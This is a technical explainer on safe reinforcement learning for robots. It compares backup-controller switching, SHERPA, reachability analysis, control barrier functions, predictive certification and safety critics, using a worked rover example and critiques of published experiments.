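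The safety theorem rests on the assumption that the error h stays bounded near the target. In symbols, hᵀPh ≤ κ, where P is a matrix that comes from the teacher's calculation and κ is a number that the designer has to supply. If W(t) = e(t)ᵀPe(t) measures the distance from the target, the teacher's rule guarantees that

W(t + 1) < αW(t) + (1 + φ)κ/φ

where α is less than 1 and φ is a positive setting. The first term shrinks the distance at every step, and the second is the most that the model's errors can add. W therefore settles at or below (1 + φ)κ/(φ(1 − α)). If this value is small enough, the robot returns to the student's region without breaking a limit on the way. If κ is too large, the theorem no longer guarantees a return.

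The theorem also requires the robot to start within a certain distance of the target, in a region Mao and colleagues call a patch. Their published settings for a simulated four-legged robot violate this condition. The teacher takes over at 60% of a safety limit and aims for 15% of that value, or 9% of the limit. The patch extends 30 percentage points from there, to 39%, so the robot is outside it when the teacher takes over. For the real robot, they give the inner boundary as 60% in one place and 30% in another, and each value breaks one of the theorem's conditions. The settings for a simulated cart-pole satisfy both conditions. The cause may be a misprint, but with the published settings, the guarantee covers neither of the experiments with four-legged robots.

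The student learns by an actor-critic method with two replay buffers, one for its own experience and one for the teacher's. Training draws each batch of L samples from both, taking

min( L, ⌈L(ρ₁V + ρ₂)⌉ )

samples from the teacher's buffer. The brackets mean rounding up, V rises from 0 at the desired state to 1 near the safety limits, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are settings. The aim is to make rare, dangerous situations count for more when the robot is in one. How much this matters depends on the settings. In the cart-pole test, the teacher's samples filled the whole batch once V reached 0.09. In the simulated terrain test, they made up 26 of 512 samples at the desired state and only 31 at V = 1.

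### What the Real-DRL experiments found

The real-robot tests used a Unitree A1, a dog-sized four-legged robot, walking indoors in 15-second episodes. Its student had trained in simulation at 0.6 m/s and then had to walk at 0.35 m/s. Mao and colleagues compared Real-DRL with a policy straight from simulation and with the same kind of policy given further learning but no teacher. Both of these policies broke the safety limits on height or speed, even though their training had included random delays and friction. Real-DRL stayed within the limits.

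Mao and colleagues switched the teacher off in episodes 1 and 20 to test what the student had learned. By episode 20, after 300 seconds of walking, the student kept the robot safe alone, though this claim rests on one reported 15-second episode. Cao and colleagues had reported the same result after the same 300 seconds, but this is weak confirmation because the two projects share authors and use nearly the same set-up. Mao and colleagues also found that the protected robot stayed safe under three combinations of disturbances, which included a kick, a sideways push, a fault in its computing platform and a load of about 1.8 kg dropped on its back. They do not state the number of runs for either set of tests.

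The other main test took place entirely in simulation. A Unitree Go2 robot had to pass four waypoints on rough ground with loose stones, trees and patches of ice. Mao and colleagues tested each learned policy after 4,500 training episodes:

| Method | Outcome | Waypoints reached | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLF-DRL (reward favours stability) | Fell | 0 | – | – |
| Phy-DRL (learned action added to a physics-based one) | Collided | 1 | – | – |
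| Runtime assurance (backup with a fixed model) | Fell | 2 | – | – |
| Neural Simplex (backup with a fixed model) | Collided | 2 | – | – |
| Teacher alone | Finished | 4 | 55.5 s | 26.8 kJ |
| Real-DRL | Finished | 4 | 45.3 s | 21.7 kJ |

Real-DRL finished 18% sooner than the teacher alone and used 19% less energy, which suggests that the student learned to do more than copy its teacher. But the table contains only one result per method. On ground with random obstacles and ice, one run cannot show how often each method would fall, or whether a ten-second difference would recur in repeated runs. A separate comparison supports updating the model. On ground covered with random stones, a teacher with a fixed model failed to keep the robot safe, while one with an updated model succeeded. Mao and colleagues show this in a video but do not report the number of trials.

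### Late triggers and wrong models

The switching rule looks ahead because a monitor that checks only the present state can switch too late. If the rover is 2.3 m from the drop and moving at 2 m/s, it can still stop in 2 m, so such a monitor lets the learner accelerate. A tenth of a second later, the rover has 2.095 m left but needs 2.205 m to stop, so it goes over the edge at about 0.5 m/s even if it brakes.

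Nesti and colleagues left out the look-ahead on their pendulum because the computer had little time to spare. They acknowledge that a single bad command could in principle have pushed the pendulum beyond recovery. However, they argue that the ellipsoid they used as a boundary was much smaller than the true recoverable region, and they report that the problem never occurred in extensive experiments. A cautious boundary is a reasonable substitute for the look-ahead on a laboratory pendulum, which can fall over harmlessly. On a hazardous site, engineers would want to know the largest jump that one action can cause and make the margin at least that wide.

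Computation also causes delays. The real Unitree A1 ran at 30 steps per second, or 33 milliseconds per step. Mao and colleagues' fast solver for the teacher's inequalities took 14 milliseconds on a desktop computer, 36 on a small Nvidia computer for robots and 150 on a Raspberry Pi 4. On the Raspberry Pi, the robot would take more than four steps before the teacher had a new rule. Cao and colleagues run the teacher continuously alongside the student so that a recent rule is always ready. Nesti and colleagues also use software to isolate the backup in its own protected part of the computer, and on the pendulum their monitor also checks whether the neural network's output has arrived on time.

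However fast it is, a backup can fail if it relies on a wrong model. On the loose gravel, the rover can brake at only 0.5 m/s², half its usual rate. A monitor that still assumes 1 m/s² would let the learner accelerate when the rover is 2.5 m from the drop, since it requires only 2.41 m. But stopping from 2.1 m/s on the gravel takes 4.41 m, so the rover would go over the edge even if the learner, monitor and backup all worked as designed.

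Engineers can assume the worst braking the ground might allow. With 0.5 m/s², the monitor would require 4.615 m before letting the rover accelerate, which is safe on gravel but keeps it unnecessarily far from the drop on firm ground. Engineers can also test how sensitive the boundary is to errors in the model. Nesti and colleagues varied the numbers in their pendulum model by 5% and sampled the boundary of the ellipsoid in simulation. They found no state that the monitor would wrongly accept, though they point out that sampling cannot prove there are none. The change in braking from firm ground to gravel is also far larger than 5%.

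Real-DRL measures its model's error during operation. The teacher compares the state that the model predicted with the one that the sensors report, and if the difference exceeds the assumed bound, it adds a correction to its action. This should help with lasting errors, such as those caused by a heavy load. However, the teacher can correct an error only after the robot has experienced it. The method also assumes that the error changes little from one measurement to the next, which is doubtful when a foot lands on ice. The motors cannot cancel every kind of error, and Mao and colleagues do not prove that the corrected action stays within the motors' limits.

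### Robots that cannot simply stop

Braking works as a backup for a rover because it is safe when stationary on firm ground. A walking robot in mid-stride or a drone in flight cannot safely switch off its motors, so Bastani uses resting points that need active control, such as standing upright or hovering. Around each point, he calculates a region in which a feedback controller provably holds the robot. The calculation requires the robot to be described by polynomial equations. For other robots, he uses an approximation, and the proof no longer strictly applies.

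The switching rule needs only a set of states that the backup can maintain, and the robot does not have to be at rest in them. An aeroplane circling at a safe height could therefore qualify, but the backup has to include a way to land before the fuel or battery runs out.

Some backup controllers can avoid further harm but cannot undo what has happened. Phan and colleagues simulated an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes. It cannot remove insulin after an overdose, and its strongest safety measure is to turn off the pump. The monitor must therefore refuse a dose if turning off the pump afterwards would be too late, even if the patient's blood sugar is still normal. The same reasoning would apply to a robot that releases a chemical or drops a load.

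Moving obstacles are harder to handle because they can hit a robot arm even when it is at rest. Kiemel and Kröger note that no method can guarantee to avoid obstacles that move arbitrarily, and they suggest virtual walls to keep the arm out of places where such obstacles occur. In a collapsing building, there may be no area free of moving obstacles, and a spot that was safe when the monitor checked it may become unsafe. Where engineers cannot specify a safe resting state in advance, a robot can search for a backup as it explores, as the SHERPA algorithm does.

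### Does switching distort learning?

A backup controller changes the data the robot learns from. If it replaces every unsafe action and the replay buffer records only the replacement, the data never show the bad outcomes of the actions the learner proposed. The learner may then keep proposing unsafe actions for as long as the backup is there to override them.

Phan and colleagues trained policies to control a simulated inverted pendulum for a million steps with two standard algorithms. Whenever the backup replaced an unsafe action, they recorded the backup's action. They then tested each policy from 1,000 random starting states, ending a run as soon as the policy proposed an unrecoverable action. Every run ended this way, after about 15 steps on average. Replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones during training produced equally bad policies.

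Phan and colleagues addressed this by recording the learner's own proposal with a large penalty, even though the pendulum never carried it out. With either algorithm, all 1,000 test runs then reached the full 500 steps without an unrecoverable proposal. They trained one policy for each combination of algorithm and method, but a difference of 1,000 failures to none, repeated with a second algorithm, is unlikely to be chance.

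The same remedy worked for continued learning on Phan and colleagues' simulated rover. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the learner retrained during the 70,974 steps in which the backup was driving. They then tested the policy without a backup from 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs and reached the target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 runs and reached the target in 970. Even 3 million extra samples of ordinary training helped less, probably because the retraining concentrated on situations in which the policy had gone wrong.

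To record an action that the robot did not take, the program has to predict what would have happened. Phan and colleagues do this by simulating one step. With a poor model, the learner would train partly on false outcomes. But one step is much easier to predict than a whole braking manoeuvre, and the penalty depends only on the monitor's decision.

Real-DRL does record the teacher's actions, which seems to conflict with Phan and colleagues' result. In its cart-pole test, a student that learned from the teacher's experience improved faster and more steadily than one that used only its own, averaged over five random starting states. After about 50 episodes, the teacher rarely had to step in. One possible explanation is that Real-DRL keeps the student's own experience in a separate buffer and rewards moving towards the desired state, so the student gets a warning before it reaches the boundary.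 Mao and colleagues did not compare this approach with penalties for refused proposals, and it is unclear which would work better on a real robot.

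## How can a rough hand-built model predict danger?

Engineers rarely know exactly how well a rover's brakes will work on a given patch of ground, but they can often put limits on it. A bounding model uses such limits to predict a range of possible next states. If the limits are right, the range must contain the true next state. Suppose engineers know only that the brakes will slow the rover at between 1 and 2 m/s². From 2 m/s, the rover will travel 1 to 2 m before stopping, so a safe controller has to leave at least 2 m of clear ground ahead.

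If data from the same ground raise the lower limit to 1.5 m/s², the distance to leave falls to

2²/(2 × 1.5) = 1.33 m.

The new limit lets the rover work 67 cm closer to a drop at the same speed, although its brakes have not improved. That gain depends entirely on the limit being correct. A hundred stops at 1.5 m/s² or better do not prove that the next one will be as good, and a single patch of loose gravel would make the limit false.

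### Why predicted ranges widen

Mannucci and colleagues write the true law of motion as D, which gives a single next state, and the bounding law as D̂, which gives a set containing that state. A program that uses D̂ must check every state in the set before it accepts an action. To look further ahead, it applies D̂ to the whole set, then to the resulting larger set, and so on.

The uncertainty grows as the rover brakes. If it brakes from 2 m/s at between 1 and 2 m/s², the distance in metres it has covered after t seconds is between 2t − t² and 2t − t²/2 for the first second. This range is t²/2 wide, or 5 mm after 0.1 s, 12.5 cm after 0.5 s and 50 cm after 1 s. After 2 s, when the rover has stopped even at the lower braking rate, the range is 1 m wide.

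This makes it hard to choose how far ahead to look. If the program looks too far ahead, the range may become so wide that it includes a hazard whatever the robot does, and the prediction no longer helps the robot choose an action. If the program doesn't look far enough ahead, it can miss lead-to-fatal states. For example, a prediction that covers half a second gives little protection to a rover that needs up to 2 s to stop.

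### SHERPA: searching for a way back

The Safety Handling Exploration with Risk Perception Algorithm (SHERPA) is an early attempt to deal with this problem in unknown surroundings. Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues introduced it in *SHERPA* (2015), an aerospace conference paper. The journal version, *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2018), added a second algorithm, OptiSHERPA.

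SHERPA does not need a map of the fatal states or a backup controller designed in advance. It needs a bounding model and a sensor that gives a warning whenever a fatal state lies within a known distance. If the sensor gives no warning, everything within that distance is free of fatal states, though it may still contain lead-to-fatal ones. Nunes (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describes the algorithm's main loop, which works roughly as follows:

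1. The program uses the sensor to update its record of which states are free of danger.
2. The learning policy proposes an action.
3. The bounding model predicts the range of states that the action could lead to. If the range is not entirely within the area recorded as safe, the program rejects the action and tries another.
4. The program searches for a backup, which is a short sequence of actions that would bring the robot back from there.
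5. If it finds one, the robot takes the proposed action and keeps the new backup in reserve. If it finds none after a set number of attempts, the robot carries out the backup it already has and starts again.

A backup has to end close to a state the robot has visited before. *Safe Curriculum Learning for Linear Systems with Parametric Unknowns* (De Buysscher, Pollack and van Kampen, 2022) also requires the whole route back to stay within the known safe states. Because a state includes speed, a rover that passes the same rock at twice its earlier speed has not returned to a visited state.

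Robots have good reason to aim for states they have already visited. If a robot could return exactly to an earlier state, and its surroundings did not change, it could repeat the same loop indefinitely without meeting a fatal state. Returning only close to an earlier state is weaker evidence of safety. Near a drop, for example, a rover 10 cm further forward than last time may already be unable to stop.

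In the 2018 paper, Mannucci and colleagues report that SHERPA avoided dangerous states in a simplified simulation of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. SHERPA was less successful in a later simulation by Nunes, in which the quadrotor flew in a room 3 m wide and 2 m high with a policy that chose actions at random. Over 10,000 episodes, it lasted 148.0 steps on average without SHERPA and 171.5 with it, an increase of 16%. Looking ten steps ahead instead of five raised the average to 216.0, but computing time also rose quickly. Most crashes happened because the quadrotor had picked up more speed than its limited controls could cancel, which means it had entered the lead-to-fatal states that SHERPA is supposed to prevent. A random policy is a severe test, but these results show that SHERPA's protection depends heavily on how far it looks ahead.

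### Ranking actions when no backup is certain

In systems with more complicated motion, a search for a complete backup may fail too often to be useful. OptiSHERPA therefore compares actions using scores called safety metrics. Mannucci and colleagues tested OptiSHERPA in a simulation of an aircraft holding its altitude. Their 2016 paper describes a related method in more detail and gives results for two metrics.

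The 2016 method divides the state space into tiles. For each tile and action, the bounding model gives all the tiles the robot could reach in one step. The program repeats this lookup for a few steps, holding the action constant, and then scores the set of tiles where the robot might end up.

The operative metric uses the warning sensor and gives each predicted tile a value of 1 if the robot has visited it, 0 if the sensor has shown it to be safe, −100 if it is unknown and −1,000,000 if it is possibly fatal. The score is the average of these values. One possibly fatal tile among 100 lowers the score to about −10,000, while entirely unknown territory scores −100, so the robot would choose the unknown territory. The proximity metric gives higher scores to predictions close to visited states. It subtracts points for the distance between the centre of the prediction and the nearest visited tile,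 and for the spread of the prediction. Engineers give more weight to quantities that are hard to control.

Mannucci and colleagues first simulated a quadrotor in a room 10 m square. The controller knew only that its acceleration was between 0.24 and 0.6 m/s² and its turning rate between 45° and 60° per second. The sensor warned of walls within 2.5 m. At the top permitted speed of 1.2 m/s, stopping could take

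1.2²/(2 × 0.24) = 3 m,

which is more than the sensor's range. Even at the slowest turning rate, however, the quadrotor could turn in a circle with a radius of about 1.5 m. In the simulation, it did usually avoid walls by turning.

In the second task, an aircraft had to stay within 80 feet of its starting altitude for a minute, without tilting so far into the airflow that it might stall. The controller used the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down, and knew the elevator's effect to within 5%. The results were as follows:

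| How the controller chose actions | Quadrotor: runs completed | Quadrotor: average length (maximum 300 steps) | Aircraft: runs completed | Aircraft: average length (maximum 600 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 19.3 | – | 60 |
| Operative metric | 100% | 300 | 15.7% | 154 |
| Proximity metric | 44% | 161 | 22% | 350 |

Mannucci and colleagues do not state the number of runs, but the differences are large. The operative metric kept the quadrotor safe while it explored. With the proximity metric, the quadrotor often ended up flying in circles, where it stayed safe but learned nothing new.

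Both metrics usually failed on the aircraft, even though its model was much more accurate than the quadrotor's. The elevator changes altitude only indirectly, by changing first the pitch, then the angle to the airflow, and finally the flight path. The program predicted at most half a second ahead, so the aircraft could sink slowly while every prediction still appeared safe. Once no safe commands were left, the controller chose a command at random and soon failed. Narrowing the estimated range of the elevator's effect would not have helped much, because the program still would not have predicted far enough ahead for the way the aircraft moves.

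The tiles also widen predictions. Each tile in the quadrotor's room was half a metre wide. A quadrotor drifting at 0.1 m/s moves only 5 cm in a step, but it can cross into the next tile if it starts near the edge, and the program has to allow for that at every step. After five steps, its prediction can extend five tiles, or 2.5 m, although the quadrotor has moved only 25 cm. Smaller tiles would reduce this error, but the program would need many more of them, and this simulation already used 480,000.

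Nunes later combined the two metrics, using proximity in normal operation and the operative metric after a warning. The combination outperformed one metric on the quadrotor and the other on the aircraft, so it is a reasonable choice when nobody knows in advance which metric will work. However, the program was too slow to run in real time.

Nunes also replaced the intervals with ellipsoids sized from measured errors in the model, so engineers did not have to supply limits. To measure the errors, the program took 50 random actions, each from the same starting state. That is easy in a simulator, but a real aircraft would have to fly back to that state 50 times before it had any bounds to protect it. De Buysscher and colleagues instead estimated the model while the controller was learning. Their design assumes a linearised system whose motions in different directions do not affect each other,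 which is a considerable simplification for most robots.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis works backwards from the fatal states to find every state from which the robot could be forced into one, so it avoids the problem of SHERPA's short look-ahead.

The calculation treats safety as a game between the robot and an imaginary opponent. At each step, the robot chooses an action to stay safe, and the opponent then chooses the most harmful disturbance within set limits, such as the strongest gust of wind or the weakest braking. Let l(s) be the distance from state s to the nearest fatal state, counted as negative if s is itself fatal. The program starts with V₀(s) = l(s) and repeats

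Vₖ₊₁(s) = min( l(s), maxₐ min_w Vₖ(s′) )

where s′ is the next state after action a and disturbance w. The inner part finds the robot's best action against the worst disturbance. The outer minimum ensures that a later recovery cannot cancel out an earlier crash. When V stops changing, it gives the smallest distance from danger that the robot can guarantee from each state, for as long as it operates. States with a positive V are safe. Those with a negative V are either fatal or lead-to-fatal.

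For the rover, the opponent always chooses the weakest braking. At 2 m/s and 1.5 m from the drop, a lower limit of 1 m/s² on braking gives V = 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 m, so the rover can't stop in time. If the lower limit is 1.5 m/s², V = 1.5 − 1.33 = 0.17 m, and the rover can stop before the drop. The learner may take any action until the robot reaches the boundary, where the robot must take the action that keeps V from falling.

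Gillula and Tomlin placed a learning algorithm inside a controller that used reachability analysis to guard against the worst case. In one application, a quadrotor had to keep a ground vehicle in view while learning how the vehicle moved, knowing only the limits of that movement. In 2016, Mannucci and colleagues called Gillula and Tomlin's applications of reachability analysis very promising.

Worst-case limits can leave the robot very little freedom, while learned limits can be wrong. *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* describes a compromise. The program learns the unknown part of the motion from data, repeatedly recalculates the safe set, and checks the model during operation. The method avoided an unsafe condition that earlier approaches did not, and the tests included a simulated cart-pole and a real quadrotor.

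V is usually computed on a grid, and the grid's size severely limits the method. With 20 intervals per variable, a rover described by distance and speed needs 400 cells, and a system with four variables needs 160,000. A drone with 12 variables, covering its position, orientation and their rates of change, needs about 4 × 10¹⁵ cells, or 4,000 terabytes at one byte per cell. The calculation also requires the locations of the fatal states. If the rover discovers a new drop, it has to update V before relying on it.

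### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function avoids storing a score for every state. Engineers instead write a formula h(s) that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. At each step, the controller has to satisfy

h(next) ≥ (1 − η) h(now)

where η is between 0 and 1. If h starts positive, it can never become negative while this condition holds. With η = 0.1, the margin can shrink by at most 10% per step, so the robot slows down as it gets closer to the boundary.

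For the rover, h can be the distance to the drop minus the distance it needs to stop. At 2 m/s, with guaranteed braking of 1 m/s², the rover needs 2 m to stop, so h is 1.2 m when the drop is 3.2 m away. If η is 0.1 and a step lasts 0.1 s, h must be at least 1.08 m after the next step. Holding speed would reduce it to 1 m, so the controller brakes at about 0.4 m/s². With η = 1, h only has to stay at or above zero. This is the Simplex monitor's test, and it would still let the rover accelerate at this distance.

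Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, combined such a function with ordinary reinforcement learning and a rough model. They write the robot's motion as

s(t + 1) = f(s) + g(s)a + d(s)

where f and g come from the hand-built model and d is everything it leaves out. The program learns d with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown function from measurements. It also gives a margin of error, which is small near the data and large far from them.

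At every step, the learner proposes an action u, and the program looks for the smallest correction a that makes it safe:

minimise |a| + Kε, subject to h_low ≥ (1 − η) h(now) − ε

Here h_low is the predicted value of h after the corrected action u + a, reduced by the model's margin of error. The corrected action also has to stay within the motors' limits. As the robot gathers data, the margin of error shrinks and the corrections can become smaller.

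The term ε lets the program break the safety condition if no available action can satisfy it. K is very large, such as 10¹², so the program uses ε only as a last resort. If ε never exceeds some maximum, the robot can leave the safe set by no more than that maximum divided by η. With a maximum of 1 cm and η = 0.1, the limit is 10 cm. Cheng and colleagues call this graceful degradation, which is a fair description when a car ends up slightly too close to another. But if h measures the distance to a cliff edge, leaving the safe set by any amount means going over the edge.

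Under the theorem, the robot stays in the safe set with probability 1 − δ if the program always finds a solution with ε = 0. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a two-standard-deviation margin, which corresponds to 95% confidence, but that figure applies to each prediction separately, not to a whole run.

### What the barrier-function simulations found

In the first simulation, a motor had to keep a pendulum within 1 radian, or about 57°, of upright. The hand-built model overstated both the mass and the length by 40%. Cheng and colleagues used two common learning algorithms. With the barrier function, neither let the pendulum leave the safe region at any point in training, while both left it by a wide margin without the barrier function. Early in training, the pendulum stayed near the edge of the region, because the learner kept proposing bad actions and the program corrected them only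 as much as necessary. By the end, the learned controller needed no corrections. (Cheng and colleagues also fed earlier corrections back into training, which affects how fast the policy learns.)

This model underestimated the motor's effect on the pendulum by more than 40%. That effect is proportional to 1/(mass × length²), so the model predicted only 1/1.4³, or about 36%, of the true value. This error depends on the motor command, but the theorem assumes that d depends on the state alone. The theorem therefore doesn't cover this simulation, though the simulation gives some evidence that the method can tolerate a bad model.

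The second simulation had five cars in a line, with the learner controlling the fourth. The model left out the car's drag and described the neighbouring drivers inaccurately. The barrier function required a gap of at least 2 m, and the cars always kept to it. Without the barrier function, almost every trial included collisions, even late in training. One of the two algorithms never learned to drive well, but it stayed safe with the barrier function.

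The optimisation is fast because the program solves it only for the current state, but finding h is difficult. If an engineer used only the distance to the drop, h would be 1.5 m for the rover that is 1.5 m away at 2 m/s, even though that rover can no longer avoid going over. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a valid safe set and that computing one can take a lot of work. Learning the model also gets slower as data accumulate, because the computation for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so they used only the latest 1,000 or so.

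### Predictive safety certification

Engineers who cannot write a suitable h can have the program plan ahead at every step. Predictive safety certification searches for the action closest to the learner's proposal that begins a safe plan. The plan must keep the robot within its limits for N steps and end in a terminal set, where a known backup controller can keep it safe. This method computes a new recovery plan each time, whereas Bastani's model predictive shielding checks a single existing recovery policy.

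*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) uses an ensemble of five small neural networks as the model. Each network predicts the next state and its uncertainty, which the program represents as an ellipsoid. Each network's ellipsoids form a tube around the planned path. The program accepts a plan only if all five tubes stay within the limits and end in the terminal set.

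The plan includes feedback, which steers the robot back towards the planned path and so keeps the tubes from widening too much. If a new error of up to 0.1 arises at each step and nothing corrects it, the total can reach 1 after ten steps. If feedback removes a fifth of the existing error at each step, the total is at most 0.45 after ten steps and never exceeds 0.5.

If the program finds no acceptable plan, the robot continues with the previous one, which still leads to the terminal set. This keeps the robot safe as long as its real motion stays within the predictions. Gronauer and colleagues describe that assumption as very strong, because a learned model is accurate only where it has data. All five networks learn from the same data, so they can all be wrong in the same way. If a rover has driven only on firm ground, the networks may all predict that it will brake on gravel as it does on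 firm ground.

A rough hand-built model can help where data are scarce. Gronauer and colleagues tested their method with the networks alone and with the networks correcting a physics model whose parameters were 20% off. They simulated a pendulum, a cart-pole, a two-joint arm and a drone, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Before training, a simple safe controller collected 8,000 samples, which would take less than three minutes on a robot running at 50 steps per second.

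Even without the physics model, the method caused far fewer violations than constrained policy optimisation and a Lagrangian method, but it earned somewhat less reward than the best competing method. Adding the inaccurate physics model cut violations by a further factor of about ten without reducing reward, leaving none on the pendulum and almost none on the drone. The cart-pole remained difficult because its pole starts in an unstable position and soon reaches states that the controller has not yet learned to handle.

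These results are encouraging for rough models, but they understate the risk on a real site. Gronauer and colleagues tried a range of settings for each method and reported only the best, so the totals leave out violations during that search. The program usually failed to find a plan in at most 2% of steps, but on the arm it failed in about 39% in the worst case. After N failures in a row, it replaced the hard limits with penalties, and the safety argument no longer applied. A 20% error in a parameter is also a milder problem than gravel that halves the rover's braking.

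Planning doesn't need a grid over all possible states, so it can handle the drone's 12 variables. But computation grows with the cube of the number of steps planned ahead, so doubling the steps takes about eight times as much computation. It also grows with the cube of the combined number of state variables, actions and constraints. To keep this manageable, Gronauer and colleagues used at most 20 neurons in each hidden layer and placed limits on no more than two state variables. They left faster computation, and with it tests on real robots, to future work.

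### Simplified models of complex robots

A humanoid with 30 joints has at least 60 state variables, a position and a velocity for each joint. That is too many for a grid to cover, and planning with them at every step would be slow. Engineers can instead describe the robot by the few quantities that matter most for safety, such as the position and velocity of its centre of mass. Tracking these in two horizontal directions takes four variables, and a grid that divides each variable into 20 intervals has 160,000 cells.

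*Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Zhou, 2022) uses a simplified (reduced-order) model to decide when a corrective controller should take over. The method first estimates the safe region from this model, then updates the estimate as it observes the real system. For robots with no obvious simplified description, Zhou also developed a way to find one from simulated data. The test systems included a quadcopter and a humanoid.

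A simplified model of the robot discards information that may matter. Two humanoids can have the same centre of mass and velocity, and so be identical in the model, even though one has both feet planted and the other has a foot caught behind a rock. Zhou therefore gives each cell an estimated probability of being safe, along with a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. The learner stays in control only while the estimated probability is high enough. This is more realistic than labelling each cell safe or unsafe, but it gives up a strict guarantee. If the first estimate is too optimistic, it may be corrected only after the robot falls.

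### Comparing the methods

| Method | What engineers have to provide | What it guarantees if that is correct | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHERPA | Limits on the robot's motion and a hazard sensor with a known range | A safe route back to near a visited state | Rises quickly with look-ahead; versions with tiles also grow exponentially with the number of variables |
| Reachability analysis | Limits on motion and disturbances, and the location of fatal states | Permanent safety against the worst permitted disturbance | Exponentially with the number of variables |
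| Control barrier function | A rough model with a margin of error, and a valid h | The robot stays in the safe set, with a stated probability if the margin comes from data | Low at each step, but finding h can be very expensive |
| Predictive certification | A backup controller, safe starting data and models that capture the real motion | The robot always has a plan that leads to the terminal set | With the cube of look-ahead and of problem size |
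| Reduced-order model | A simplified description and a corrective controller | An estimate of safety only | Depends on the number of simplified variables |

For a rover whose safety depends only on distance and speed, reachability analysis is the best choice if engineers can map the drops, because it gives the strongest guarantee and needs only a small grid. The result can also serve as the barrier function, because from any state with a positive V, some action keeps V from falling, so the barrier condition always has a solution. SHERPA needs the least advance knowledge of the site but gives a weaker guarantee. For a drone or walking robot, engineers have to choose between planning a limited distance ahead and simplifying the robot's model.

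Most of the results here date from 2015 to 2024 and come from small simulations, so they do not show what current computers and learning methods could achieve. Mao and colleagues have since used a hand-built model on a real four-legged robot, with a physics-based teacher that updates the model while protecting the robot.

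## Can a robot learn to avoid danger without a model?

A robot with no model, no earlier data, no warning signal and no safe controller cannot tell a fatal action from a harmless one before trying it. Suppose a robot exploring an earthquake-damaged building stops at a doorway. The floor beyond may be solid, or it may have cracked from below so that it will collapse under the robot's weight. Dust covers the floor and the robot's sensors give the same readings either way, so any rule for choosing actions must give the same probability p of entering in both cases. If the floor is cracked, the robot falls with probability p. It can rule out a fall only by setting p = 0, but then it never enters when the floor is solid either. Waiting outside doesn't help, because the readings stay the same.

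A better learning algorithm cannot solve this problem, because it would receive identical input in both buildings. Formal lower bounds on learning speed make versions of this argument precise. The robot needs knowledge from elsewhere. A model might show that floors of this type can bear its weight. Data from similar buildings might show that one such floor in a thousand collapses. If weak floors sag under a light touch, the robot could treat sagging as a warning, but only if someone already knows that they sag. A safe controller would at least give the robot something harmless to do, since without one it doesn't know that even stopping is safe.

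Model-free methods do without the first kind of knowledge, so they depend more on the others, especially data about failures. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, accept that learning to be safe requires visiting unsafe states. They suggest getting this experience where failure does little harm: with a person present, at low speed, in simulation, or from records of past incidents such as car accidents.

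In *Safe Online Exploration with Nonlinear Constraints*, Quint, Wirka and Scott propose a nonlinear safety layer that needs no training in advance, for hazardous places where no earlier data exist. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks, a linear version became too cautious in environments where the nonlinear one did not. But as the doorway argument shows, a layer that starts with no experience cannot protect the robot from a danger that gives no sign before the first failure. A real robot, unlike a simulated one, may not be able to start again after failing.

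### How a safety critic estimates risk

A safety critic is a learned function that estimates the risk of a later violation after an action. Let cₜ be 1 if the state at step t breaks a safety limit and 0 otherwise, and suppose that each run ends at its first violation. For a given policy, the critic estimates

Q_risk(sₜ, aₜ) = E( cₜ + γcₜ₊₁ + γ²cₜ₊₂ + … )

At most one of these costs can be 1, so if γ = 1, the sum is 1 when the run ends in a violation and 0 when it doesn't. Its average is then the probability of a violation. With a smaller γ, later violations count less.

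There are two cases. If cₜ = 1, the run is over and the sum is 1. If cₜ = 0, the first term disappears, and what remains is γ times the same sum starting one step later. Together, these give the recursive equation

Q_risk(sₜ, aₜ) = cₜ + (1 − cₜ) γ E( Q_risk(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) )

The safety critic trains the same way as a reward critic, with the right-hand side as its target. Training requires no predictive model, only records and a way to recognise violations.

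The critic also needs examples of failure, because if every recorded cost is 0, a critic that outputs zero everywhere satisfies the equation perfectly. Training on data from a rover that had only ever driven safely could produce such a critic, which would predict the same risk for driving over a cliff as for crossing a plain.

A risk threshold ε turns the critic into a safety filter that rejects any action with Q_risk(s, a) > ε. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) used γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.3 in one simulated navigation task. With these values, a crash that is certain to happen in k steps has a risk score of 0.8ᵏ, which is 0.33 at five steps and 0.26 at six. The filter therefore doesn't reject actions leading to such a crash until it is five steps away.

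That would be too late for the rover driving towards a drop at 2 m/s. If it has just passed the last point where it could stop, it will go over the edge nearly 20 steps later, even with full braking. With these settings, a perfectly trained critic would give this state a score of about 0.8²⁰ = 0.01, the same as for a 1% chance of an immediate crash. A larger γ gives an earlier warning, but Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and their co-workers found that if γ is too large, high risk scores spread so widely that the critic can hardly distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

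The score also depends on what the robot does next. If the data come from a clumsy early policy, even a careful action can look dangerous because reckless ones followed it. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on runs in which it already filters the robot's actions. The critic first learns from the robot's failures in a simulated pretraining environment. When the robot later learns a new task, the method removes actions above the risk threshold and chooses among the rest. In simulated navigation, walking and object-handling tasks, robots trained this way fell and dropped objects substantially less often than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

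### Recovery RL

Recovery RL adds a second policy that takes over when the risk is too high. The task policy learns only to collect reward, and the recovery policy learns only to lower the critic's risk estimate. The method works as follows:

1. Engineers collect examples of violations and use them to train the critic and the recovery policy.
2. During online learning, the task policy proposes an action.
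3. If the estimated risk is at most ε, the robot takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the recovery policy's action.
4. The program uses the result to update both policies and the critic.

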